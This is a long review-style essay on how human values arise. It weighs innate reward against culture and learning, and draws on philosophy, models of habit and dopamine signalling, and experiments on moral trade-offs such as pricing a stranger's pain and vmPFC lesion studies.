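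It is still disputed how much of a value's content comes from culture and how much from innate reward. Byrnes has since divided the innate social rewards more finely, and *Social drives 1* distinguishes sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation rewards. The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still places innate reactions and drives upstream of norm-following and the sense of justice. "Upstream" could mean that an innate drive makes people care about whatever their group calls fair, in which case culture would supply nearly all the content. It could also mean that innate sympathy and anger make some rules much easier to teach than others.

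If one society divides food by need and another by seniority, the difference probably comes from learned norms. If two people from the same society differ in how much they care about either rule, innate differences are a more likely cause, though their parents and friends may also have differed. Innate drives could also influence the concepts a child forms, because they affect what she pays attention to. One critic of Millidge noted that babies look at faces long before they have any practical need to track them. Millidge replied that such biases mainly speed up learning, and that a system without them would discover faces anyway. That is plausible for faces but less obvious for fairness, because the facts a child notices may determine which concept of fairness she forms.

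### Valuing something and merely wanting it

Philosophers have a separate reason to doubt that values are whatever reward makes people want. In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) imagines a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in hurting his opponent, not even a good that other considerations outweigh, but he still wants to do it. A person can also value two things and more strongly want the one she values less.

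Watson therefore distinguishes a person's motivational system, which is whatever moves her to act, from her valuational system, which combines with her factual beliefs to produce judgments about what to do, all things considered. Her values are the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good and defensible life. The two systems have to overlap a good deal. If the manager never showed any inclination to act fairly, we would conclude that he didn't value fairness, even if he said he did.

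Watson's account partly supports Millidge, because it makes values something people can put into words and defend, and a desire's strength doesn't determine whether it expresses a value. But it also counts against him, because it implies that someone can absorb a concept without valuing it. A woman might feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, or recoil from divorce, only because of how she was brought up. If she sees no justification for the feeling, Watson denies that it expresses one of her values and classes it with hunger and lust, as a desire independent of her judgment. Similarly, a boy who has absorbed the concept of fairness and feels bad when he breaks its rules wouldn't value fairness unless he also endorsed it.

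Millidge could answer that endorsement is another mental habit people learn from their culture. They may well learn it that way, but the habits a person would defend on reflection would still differ from those she would be glad to lose.

A more serious difficulty is that the definition demands a lot. *Gary Watson*, a set of study questions from Oxford University Press, mentions the worry that children and people with Alzheimer's disease have trouble meeting it. A four-year-old who insists on equal slices for everyone has no conception of a defensible life. Watson himself admits that crediting most adults with a coherent plan of life is something of a fiction. His distinction seems right for the squash player, but a broader definition is more useful for asking where values come from. It would count the four-year-old's concern as a value, understood as a lasting disposition to favour fair outcomes.

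### Values in the way people see their options

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that even a complete description of a person's reward system would leave out some of what that person values. Her example is Masha, an imaginary woman from a religious Jewish home who has become an atheist. Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still plans her days as if they began at sunset. If she asked herself instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might choose a different lunch, even though her tastes would be the same.

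Reward learning can't begin until something has divided the world into situations and actions, and the reward signal alone doesn't determine how. Aronowitz calls this division the state space. With a robot built to walk through hedge mazes, the designer can choose it after fixing the rewards, by picking the representation with the highest

value of representation = expected worth of the best plan it allows − cost of computing with it

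A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, while one that only has to find the exit needs just a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's goal from its state space, but the state space would only reflect values already in the reward.

Aronowitz thinks people are different because their divisions also come from perception, culture and their own past. She cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, a point at which French tends to use a new verb and German doesn't. Updating all of one's divisions after every change of mind would take a lot of computation, so it may make sense to keep old ones. Since divisions affect choices and one can't derive them from current rewards, she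 concludes that they are part of what a person values. On her view, Masha is ambivalent about religious law, and could resolve this either by changing how she thinks about lunch or by moving back towards her old values.

The experiment concerns movement rather than morals, and Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for a person's past values in how that person now divides up options. The conclusion is also stronger than it needs to be. In another of her examples, Hamza cares about birds but compares windows by the number of panes, although he knows that a visible coating protects birds better. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he did this sort of thing consistently, but he might just be bad at remembering what matters to birds.

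Aronowitz's weaker point, that we can't predict what people will favour from their rewards without knowing which options they see, is hard to deny. A father who divides his estate equally may never have asked which of his children gave up work to nurse their mother. Culture can affect his choice by making him more or less likely to ask. But this doesn't make his values verbal, since Aronowitz allows that people may divide up their options implicitly or before they have language.

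### Rules that pay off almost everywhere

In *The psychology of ultimate values* (2021), the psychologist Francesco Rigoli tries to combine inborn feeling, individual learning and society in one model. Basic values form the lowest level. They are experiences that feel good or bad without any learning, such as food, pain, social esteem and the sight of someone else in pain. Contextual values form the next level, and people acquire them because they predict basic values in a particular setting. Ultimate values form the top level. They are general rules or goals that bring good results in many settings, such as "be fair with other people" or "do not lie".

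His worked example is Alexander the Great, who has to choose between lives of conquest, philosophy and luxury. Each life implies a different action on the battlefield, in the palace and in the agora (public square), and each action has some probability of leading to reward. The last column shows the average of these probabilities if Alexander expects to be in all three places equally often.

| Ultimate value | Battlefield | Palace | Agora | Average |
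|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Charge the enemy, 0.9 | Motivate the nobles, 0.4 | Parade, 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | Flee, 0.2 | Talk to philosophers, 0.4 | Talk to philosophers, 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | Flee, 0.2 | Drink, 0.6 | Court women, 0.3 | 0.37 |

The brain then works backwards, taking reward as given and inferring which ultimate value would best account for it:

probability of a value, given reward ∝ initial probability of the value × probability of reward under it

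If all three start out equally likely, conquest gets 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.37 + 0.37), or about 0.5, and the others get 0.25 each. Alexander adopts conquest and pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli thinks people adopt values this way unconsciously, and that they evolved to do so because it makes choosing easier. Someone who follows the rule "do not lie", for example, doesn't have to work out the consequences of each lie. Conquest began as a means, but Alexander comes to want it for its own sake, without knowing that admiration and other basic values led him to it.

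The model also allows for lapses. A strong reminder of one setting makes that setting count for more in the inference, so the sight of the palace can make Alexander favour luxury. With equal starting odds, the cue strengths Rigoli gives are not quite enough for this, as conquest would still have a 0.55 chance of reward against 0.49 for luxury. If the cue made the palace the only setting that counted, luxury would have the higher chance, at 0.6 against 0.4.

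Rigoli takes a position between Millidge's and Byrnes's, in which basic values are largely innate and nearly universal, but the rules that serve them best depend on the physical environment, the available technology and the structure of society. People in similar conditions should therefore arrive at similar ultimate values. Other people influence these values by communicating ideas about which rules exist and what they lead to, and by giving or withholding approval, which is itself a basic value. A child in a village where everyone depends on the neighbours' help at harvest might learn in both ways that fairness is beneficial almost everywhere.

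The model is a theory without new data, and it is vague on the most disputed point. It starts with a list of candidate values and a probability for each, and Rigoli leaves the details of how people learn these to future work. Millidge's account of how children form the concept of fairness could fill part of that gap. The model also reduces every basic value to reward or punishment and selects only one candidate, whereas Schwartz's surveys suggest that people trade off many values at once. Rigoli suggests that all the candidates might instead motivate a person in proportion to their probabilities. Even with that change, the model works whether the initial probabilities mostly reflect what a culture teaches or are nearly equal and leave inborn feeling to decide.

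## Whether reward signals and habits in the brain carry value

Reward learning and habit may be separate processes, though people who trace values to the brain often group them together as its "reward and habit systems". Reward learning depends on how good an outcome was, but a habit might form simply because a person keeps doing the same thing. If so, a person could behave very regularly in ways that don't reflect anything they currently care about. Psychologists have a standard experiment to test whether an action depends on wanting its result.

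### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, either by letting the rat eat as much of it as it likes or by pairing it with an injection that makes the rat ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers food, so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something unpleasant.

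If the rat now presses less, the action is goal-directed. The rat must have learned that the lever produces this particular food, and its pressing must depend on how much it wants the food at the moment. If the rat presses as much as before, its pressing doesn't depend on how much it currently wants the food, so the action is a habit.

The experiment needs a control for fullness, since a rat that has just eaten may press less for any food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. They could drink that flavour for 45 minutes before one test and a different flavour before another. They drank similar amounts both times, but mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. In a related test, called contingency degradation, the food remains attractive but is delivered whether or not the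 animal presses, and animals that press out of habit tend to keep pressing in this test too.

An animal may keep pressing a lever after the reward is devalued because it stored a high worth for pressing, based on past rewards, and hasn't yet revised it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the movement directly. The habit contains something like a value only in the first case, and outcome devaluation alone can't tell the two apart.

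### Habits as stored worth or as repetition

Psychologists have traditionally preferred the second explanation, but more recent computational models of habit adopted the first. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes how neuroscientists came to use "habitual" and "model-free" almost interchangeably. If past rewards have given lever-pressing a value of 0.8 in a model-free learner, that value will still be 0.8 after a large meal, so the learner keeps pressing. The value falls only when pressing brings less reward than the learner predicted.

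The chapter raises two problems with treating habit as model-free learning. First, early psychologists such as William James and Edward Thorndike thought habits could grow through repetition, whether or not anything good followed. Second, the anatomy fits poorly. Inactivating different brain regions can make an animal more habitual or more goal-directed, which suggests separate circuits. But model-free and model-based learning seem to use largely the same regions, mostly the ones that goal-directed action needs. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that both kinds of reward learning belong to goal-directed control, and that habit is something else.

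Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model on this idea. It gives each action a habit strength in each situation, which changes according to what the animal does. In simplified form:

error = action (1 if taken, 0 if not) − current habit strength

new habit strength = old habit strength + learning rate × error

Suppose the habit strength of pressing is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. One press raises the strength to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, and a second raises it to 0.352. The rule has the same form as the one for learning from reward, but it has no reward term.

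A separate goal-directed part of the model does learn from reward, and it determines most early choices. The habit part strengthens whatever the animal does, including actions the goal-directed part selected, and gradually gains influence. In one simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never, until the rewards were swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part soon learned that B was better. The habit part still favoured A long after the swap, because it could change only once the simulated animal was consistently choosing B.

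With these assumptions, the model in *Habits without Values* reproduces the persistence of habits after outcome devaluation and contingency degradation, the effect of different reward schedules on how quickly habits form, and the tendency of people and animals to repeat earlier choices. A rat's persistence is therefore no longer evidence for a stored value, since a model without one predicts the same thing, though this doesn't establish that brains work the way the model does.

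Separating the explanations in people requires varying how often they choose an option independently of how much reward it brings. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) did this over several days of training. In one of its tasks, participants chose as instructed and earned nothing for particular choices. Choosing an option more often during training led to stronger habits at test, as the repetition model predicts. Following instructions correctly may itself be mildly rewarding, which would be hard to rule out. Still, two later modelling studies of people making sequences of choices, *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* and *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, also found effects of repetition that don't depend on reward.

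A more basic weakness of the human evidence is that the tests of habit don't agree. Nebe and colleagues compared six tasks and found no sign that they measured the same thing, or that any of them matched the habits people reported in daily life. They also note that only one laboratory study had turned human actions into habits through long training, and that two larger studies failed to replicate it. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* also reports that two ways of testing for habit, one of them outcome devaluation, gave different results. So a laboratory finding about "habit" may not apply to everyday habits, such as taking the same route to work for twenty years.

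Some persistent behaviour seems to involve stored reward. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes an experiment in which people went back to partners who had rewarded them in the past, regardless of what they now knew about those partners' worth. In another study it cites, by Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman, both model-free learning and the chaining of actions into fixed sequences contributed to people's choices. With chaining, a regular tea drinker may decide to make tea because she wants some, then put the bag in the pot and pour the water out of habit.

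### A dopamine signal about actions

The error in the repetition model is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain expected that action in that situation. When the model came out, nobody had shown that brains compute this error. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that mouse brains do.

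Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. If most were low, water was available at a port on one side, and if most were high, at a port on the other. Before training, the researchers destroyed the tail of the striatum, a region at its rear, in 11 mice and compared them with 10 controls. The mice with the damage learned more slowly and never became as accurate. Removing only the dopamine neurons that supply the region, in 9 mice compared with 5 controls, had a similar effect and didn't slow the animals' movements.

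According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), an announcement from the laboratory's institute, the damaged mice and the controls learned similarly until they were choosing correctly about 60–70% of the time. After that, the controls improved rapidly, while the damaged mice continued at their earlier pace. This suggests that the tail of the striatum contributes only once a mouse has a preference to repeat.

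Greenstreet and colleagues then measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor, in the tail of the striatum in 10 mice and in the ventral striatum in 7. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with reward and dipped when reward didn't come, as the standard theory predicts. In the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the sensor. It didn't change significantly in response to the sounds, or to a larger or smaller drink than the mouse expected.

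The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to turn at each sound, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle. A signal that only accompanied movement would have stayed the same for the same movement. The signal was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, even though the mouse had made the same turn many times, because the brain had no reason to expect that turn after the noise. These results all fit an action prediction error.

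To test whether the signal drives learning, the team used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail as mice left the central port, with 10 mice at a lower light power and 7 at a higher one. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the side they had been turning to when the light came on. The light had no immediate effect on the trial in which it came on, so it wasn't just pushing them that way. The mice didn't prefer a place where they received the light, so they didn't seem to like it either. When they could choose freely between ports, stimulating the ventral striatum drew them to the stimulated port, but stimulating the tail did not.

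In computer simulations, a mouse with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random, because it strengthened both choices equally. One with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned faster. In the combined model, reward first establishes which way to turn, repetition then strengthens the association, and control passes to the part that doesn't use reward. Consistent with this, silencing cells in the tail of the striatum hardly affected real mice early in training, but it had a growing effect once they were more than about 65% accurate.

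Greenstreet and colleagues infer that a habit can preserve actions that were worth doing in the long run, even though no reward signal maintains the habit. This may be useful when rewards fluctuate, but the habit stores only the action and not its purpose.

### Whether the signal is really free of value

It may be too early to call the signal value-free. In The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw pointed out that dopamine falls when an expected reward doesn't arrive, but that nobody had shown a similar fall when an animal withholds an expected action. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the mouse study, replied that holding back often means tensing muscles, which might count as an unexpected action. If he is right, this part of the theory will be hard to test.

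The tail of the striatum also responds to threats such as loud sounds and puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in the same mice. In *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, the dopamine response to air puffs normally faded as mice got used to them, and preventing this fading made the mice worse at learning about a water reward. Two sets of dopamine neurons may supply the region, one signaling movement and the other threat. Until someone separates them, it is safer to say that the movement signal does not reflect reward than that nothing in the region reflects good or bad.

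Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, try to explain both signals with one theory. They propose that the dopamine system seeks reward but also pays a price for departing from its usual behaviour:

net worth = reward − weight × departure from the usual pattern of choices

They measure departure with a standard formula for the difference between two sets of probabilities. If a mouse used to turn left half the time and now does so 90% of the time, the departure is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Multiplying by a weight of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.11. Once the mouse's usual rate has risen to 80%, the penalty for turning left 90% of the time drops to about 0.01, much as the dopamine signal shrank in the real mice. In their simulations, the penalty helped whenever actions temporarily stopped affecting outcomes, because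 it kept the learner from abandoning what had worked.

On this account, habits carry some value, but it is the same for any routine, good or bad. A brain can value sticking to its usual behaviour without valuing the behaviour itself, so the theory is little help in inferring a particular value from a particular habit. Mahajan and Seymour took up the two signals again in *Entropy regularised reinforcement learning reconciles aversive and action prediction errors* (2026).

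It is also unclear whether habits require action prediction errors. In May 2025, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre said the team was still testing this, and later work has mostly addressed how to interpret the signal. An obvious experiment would be to block the signal during long training, then devalue the water. If mice without the signal stopped choosing while normal mice carried on, the case for a value-free source of habit would be much stronger.

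### Dopamine and cues that mean nothing

If dopamine can signal unexpected actions, it might also signal other surprises. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, using 14 rats and four neutral cues. At first, cue A was followed by cue B, and cue C by cue D, with no food and nothing for the rats to do. Dopamine initially rose at every cue, but this response shrank as the cues became familiar. It shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they couldn't.

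Fading novelty can't explain that difference, because the rats had met all four cues equally often. When the experimenters put B before A in another 5 rats, the response to B, which had almost disappeared, returned at once. The response also returned in another group when the wrong cue followed A. If we kept the old theory by calling surprise a kind of reward, every prediction error would be a reward prediction error, and the theory would no longer rule anything out.

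The rats later learned that B meant food. When A came on again, rats with a working lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes just above the eyes, went looking for food, although food had never followed A. They did this less for C. So something they had learned without reward motivated them as soon as it was connected with something they wanted. This modestly supports Beren Millidge's view that people can learn a concept first and become attached to it afterwards, though a rat expecting food is very different from a person valuing fairness.

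Dopamine is still involved in reward, even though a dopamine response to something does not show that the animal valued it. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, describe an experiment in which people who took a drug that raises dopamine learned to pick the better-paying options more often, and won more money, than people who took one that blocks it. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports new support for the standard theory from mice that received direct stimulation of dopamine fibres instead of water.

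### Whether the brain computes worth at all

Hayden and Niv (2021) make a more radical challenge in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They doubt that the brain usually computes decision value, the worth of an option at the moment of choice. They mean value in the strict sense of a single number for each item, on a scale that covers everything from apples to free time. They accept that the brain may be able to work out such numbers when it has to.

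Many choices don't need numbers. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car takes the orange, and someone who has to get across town takes the car. For closer choices, people can use simple rules. A buyer might take the cheaper of two cars if the prices differ by more than £300, and otherwise the one with fewer miles. Suppose she considers these three:

| Car | Price | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| A | £5,000 | 60,000 |
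| B | £5,200 | 50,000 |
| C | £5,400 | 40,000 |

She prefers B to A and C to B because the prices are close, so she chooses by mileage. But she prefers A to C because A is £400 cheaper. Her choices are regular, yet no set of values for A, B and C could produce them, since B would have to be worth more than A, C more than B, and A more than C. Hayden and Niv cite evidence that rules of this general kind explain many oddities in how people choose.

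They also point out that different ways of measuring an item's value give different answers, and that experimenters can change what people choose just by directing their attention. If a value can shift with recent events to fit any choice, it explains nothing beyond what the events already explain, so it doesn't help to say that the item's value changed each time. Brain activity that rises with value might instead reflect attention, vigour or a planned movement, all of which tend to rise with value too.

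They propose instead that brains learn directly what to do. After a good result, the action becomes more likely in that situation, without the brain having to store how good it was. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) argues in reply that such a learner can act without values but still needs them to learn. In a common version, the learner compares the reward it received, say 1, with the average it has come to expect, say 0.6, and strengthens the action because the result was better. That expected reward of 0.6 is a value. This seems right, but it only partly answers Hayden and Niv, because they explicitly set aside expected future reward and deny only that people assign a value to each option when they choose.

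Other researchers defend the stronger claim. A talk listed in World Wide's *Value Signals* presents evidence that values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally linked to choices, though it acknowledges that most earlier evidence was correlational. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that dopamine neurons can create representations of value in the cells they influence. But Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex to choose by values they have experienced directly. They think the region represents how a task is structured. The experiment with neutral cues supports their view, because rats with this region switched off still preferred B, which had come with food, to D, but no longer treated A differently from C.

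People could still have motivational values even if Hayden and Niv are entirely right. A person who cares about honesty might reject dishonest options before comparing the rest, much as the buyer looks at price before mileage. She would have a lasting disposition to favour honest conduct even if her brain never calculated how much honesty is worth. But we shouldn't expect a brain scan to show that disposition as a quantity in one place.

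### What regular behaviour can show

Suppose a man buys the same ecological washing powder every week. He may care about rivers, or he may have started because it was on his partner's shopping list and never stopped. If habits come from repetition alone, buying it regularly doesn't tell us which. We could learn more by devaluing the outcome, for example by telling him that the manufacturer has been polluting a river. If he then switches brands, his choice depended on something he wanted, although that might have been his friends' good opinion rather than clean water. To separate those motives, we would have to change one outcome while keeping the other the same.

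If he doesn't switch, we can conclude less, because he may not care, or he may care and reach for the usual box without thinking. Melnikoff and colleagues note that about 70% of smokers say they want to quit, but fewer than one in ten manage it each year. A habit can therefore hide what a person values, or make them seem to value something they don't, and this includes a habit of telling the truth.

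Habits may still help produce values. Melnikoff and colleagues suggest that people partly infer what they value from what they see themselves doing. After years of buying the powder, the man might come to think of himself as someone who cares about rivers, and start to act that way in other shops. His habit would then have helped cause that value, even though it wasn't evidence of the value when it began.

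This matters for the view, held by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, that values grow out of behaviour. They count as a value any influence that makes a person favour some actions in some situations, and they assume that reward created it. But repetition could produce many of the same influences without reward, and they would persist even if the person no longer wanted what the actions achieved. The behavioural view is more plausible for actions that people learned because of their results and change when they stop wanting those results.

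## Whether moral choices use the brain's reward and valuation systems

A woman who turns down money because the deal would hurt somebody is responding to an outcome she doesn't want, so habit alone can't explain her choice. How her brain weighs the harm against the money is less clear. It might weigh both in the striatum and the vmPFC, which respond to food and money, or it might process moral considerations elsewhere and use them to override the valuation in those regions. Researchers have mostly studied this by letting people gain or lose real money at someone else's expense.

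### Survey values and giving to charity

In *Generating value(s)*, Brosch, Coppin and colleagues (2010) looked for a connection between people's answers to Schwartz's survey and activity in the striatum. They scanned 19 people who had each picked a charity to support. Each participant started with 25 Swiss francs and accepted or refused 100 offers of four kinds. The offers were made in points worth 0.6 francs each.

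| Offer | Participant's points | Charity's points | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +1 | 0 | 97% |
| Free donation | 0 | +1 | 77% |
| Costly donation | −1 | +2 | 41% |
| Control | −1 | −1 | 1% |

The participants filled in the survey after the scan. Those who put more weight on self-interest accepted fewer costly donations, with a correlation of −0.51. Their ventral striatum also responded more strongly to the reward offers, although they accepted these offers about as often as everyone else.

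A second task tested openness to change. Participants pressed a key as the letters X and Y alternated, but had to hold back when a letter repeated. In people who valued openness more, activity in the dorsal (upper) striatum differed more between successful and failed attempts to hold back.

The brain results are weaker than the behavioural one because Brosch and colleagues didn't correct for the many points they tested within the striatum, which makes chance findings more likely. With only 19 people, even the behavioural correlation between self-interest and giving could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and −0.8. Brosch and colleagues suggest that a strong response to money may reinforce selfish choices and eventually selfish values, but the cause could also run the other way, since somebody who already cares about wealth would be more pleased to get some.

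The study conflicts with earlier work on whether giving is rewarding. In the donation experiment described above, striatal activity rose when people gave money away. In this study, the people who gave most had lower striatal activity during costly donations, much as people usually do when they lose money. They instead showed more activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people's needs.

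Brosch and Sander review other experiments that favour the earlier result. In one, the striatum responded when money went to charity even if the transfer was compulsory, like a tax, and it responded more if the transfer was voluntary. In another, the experimenters made one member of each pair rich and left the other with nothing. In the richer members, the ventral striatum and vmPFC responded more strongly to money given to their partner than to money given to themselves. This result is hard to explain if these regions track only personal gain.

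### The price of a stranger's pain

Most people see giving to charity as optional, but nearly everyone condemns hurting a stranger for money. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014), the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues measured how much money people want in exchange for hurting a stranger. In each of 80 anonymous pairs, one volunteer chose in private between options such as 7 mildly painful electric shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The money was always for the chooser, but on half the trials the shocks were for the other person. At the end, the experimenters carried out one of the choices.

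According to Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, people gave up an average of 20p to prevent each shock to themselves and 40p to prevent each shock to a stranger. To add a shock, they wanted 30p if they received it and 50p if the stranger did. But they gave only about 20% of their winnings to charity, so the experiment doesn't show that they were generous in general.

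Crockett's group describes such choices with a formula. Leaving out an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, it is:

value of the more painful option = (1 − h) × extra money − h × extra shocks

Here h is harm aversion, a number between 0 and 1 that can differ between shocks to oneself and shocks to others. Suppose a man's h is 0.2 for himself and 0.3 for strangers, and he can earn an extra £1 for 3 extra shocks. If he would receive the shocks, the value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so he tends to accept. If a stranger would receive them, the value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so he tends to refuse. He tends to accept shocks to himself for more than 25p each, and shocks to a stranger for more than about 43p each.

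Other researchers have found the same preference, but it depends a good deal on how they set up the choice. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, people who only imagined the shocks chose the less painful option in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and 37% when they were for themselves. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) also found that people spare strangers more than themselves, but resist harming themselves to benefit others. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, 47 people who had to divide a fixed number of shocks between themselves and someone else split them about equally.

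*Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) compared choices about gaining money with choices about losing it. The preference for sparing strangers disappeared when people stood to lose money, and the hormone oxytocin restored it. So people don't put a fixed price of 40p on a stranger's pain. They do seem reluctant to profit from it, which is narrower than caring about strangers' welfare in every situation.

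### Drugs that change the price

If the brain's ordinary systems for reward and punishment help set this price, drugs that act on those systems should change it. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) tested two drugs in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. In one study, 89 healthy people received either a placebo or citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin. In the other, 86 received either a placebo or levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine.

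Citalopram raised the price of a shock from 35p to 60p for oneself and from 44p to 73p for a stranger. Neither drug changed how much electric current people could tolerate, so citalopram hadn't simply made the shocks hurt more. The levodopa result is less certain. Levodopa didn't significantly change the price for either recipient alone, but it narrowed the gap between the two prices, and people who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. The test of whether the two drugs affected this gap differently was inconclusive.

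This is causal evidence that the brain's chemistry of reward and punishment affects a moral choice, even when nobody has told the person anything new about right and wrong. But citalopram also made people give more weight to their own pain, which suggests a general effect on weighing harm. The levodopa result also goes against the simple idea that more dopamine makes people pursue their moral values harder. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people are usually cautious because they don't know how bad a shock feels to someone else, and that dopamine may reduce this uncertainty. Because both drugs reach the whole brain, neither result identifies the region responsible.

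### Money that is worth less

People may demand a high price for hurting a stranger because the stranger's pain seems especially bad to them, or because money seems less attractive when it comes from hurting someone. Their choices can't show which explanation is right, because h only measures the rate at which they exchange money for the stranger's pain.

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes a brain-imaging study that Crockett's group published in 2017. The insula and anterior cingulate cortex, two regions that respond to pain, were active when people expected shocks. But the strength of these regions' response to others' pain didn't predict how much more a person charged for hurting a stranger than for hurting themselves. The dorsal striatum's response to money did predict this. In people who charged more for the stranger's pain, it responded less to money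 earned by hurting the stranger than to money earned by hurting themselves.

If this is right, an extra £500 may already appeal less to the woman selling her car because she would have to deceive the buyer to get it. She wouldn't have to weigh the money's full appeal against a separate sense of duty to mention the gearbox. But the finding is a correlation across people, so a weak response could be a result of the decision to refuse the money rather than a reason for it.

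People seem to judge others by a similar calculation. In the same study, participants blamed someone more when a choice caused more pain, but less when it earned more money.

### Whether moral and material values share one scale

Reviewers have mostly concluded that the brain has no separate moral system. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025) attributes both moral and nonmoral values to a general valuation network that includes the ventral striatum and the ventromedial and lateral prefrontal cortex. According to the paper, moral decisions also need regions that represent other people's intentions and feelings.

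But sharing some regions doesn't establish that the brain values everything on a single scale. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* compared choices about money with choices about whose lives to save. The same kind of formula described both, but the areas that tracked the value of lives differed markedly from those that tracked the value of money. This shows only that some areas represent moral value more than financial value, so the two could still overlap a good deal. In an earlier brain-scanning study that Brosch and Sander describe, people rated how important they found behaviour such as correcting injustice, and how much they liked activities such as eating an apple. Rating liking engaged the vmPFC, while rating importance engaged the dorsal striatum and a different part of the medial prefrontal cortex. However, rating a value is a different task from acting on it,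 so these results may tell us more about how people describe themselves than about how they choose.

The brain could also assess moral considerations in several regions and combine the results in one. *Neural basis of corruption in power-holders* gives some evidence for this in people deciding whether to take bribes. The anterior insula tracked the moral cost of helping a cheat, and the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people, tracked the harm to a third party. Activity in the vmPFC reflected the two costs combined. If the brain works this way, it needs special knowledge to recognise a bribe as corrupt, but it can decide whether to take the money with the same machinery it uses for other choices.

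### When the vmPFC is damaged

Studies of patients with brain damage are a better test of whether moral choices need these systems. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) compared 25 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) with 15 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. Most earlier studies had fewer than ten patients.

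Participants could rest for one credit, or earn between two and ten credits by squeezing a handle at 30–70% of their maximum strength. Credits were converted into money, and on half the trials the money went to another person, whose identity was hidden when they met. This design separates selfishness from greed. In most sharing games, whatever one person gives up the other gets, so a stingy player may just want the money more. Here, participants who refused to help gained only a rest.

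The vmPFC patients worked as readily for themselves as the other groups did, but they earned about a quarter less for the other person. They accepted fewer offers to work for that person, and even after agreeing to help, they more often failed to squeeze hard enough. They succeeded 95% of the time for themselves but 87% for the other person, while healthy people succeeded about 97% of the time for both.

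The researchers captured the choices with a formula in which effort counts against reward more and more steeply:

worth of working = reward − K × effort²

Suppose, with invented figures, that the reward is 5, the effort is 4, and resting is worth 1. If K is 0.2, working is worth 5 − 0.2 × 4² = 1.8, so the person works. If K is 0.4, working is worth −1.4, so the person rests. The patients' K was roughly double that of patients with damage elsewhere when they worked for the other person, but about the same when they worked for themselves.

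This supports the claim that helping depends on a region involved in valuation, but it fits poorly with the idea that the vmPFC puts every kind of worth on one scale. If it did, damage should have disrupted choices about the patients' own rewards just as much. Willingness to help also differed by the location of the damage. Patients with damage near the midline were less willing to help, while those with damage further to the side were more willing than other vmPFC patients, so the vmPFC probably includes several areas that do different jobs.

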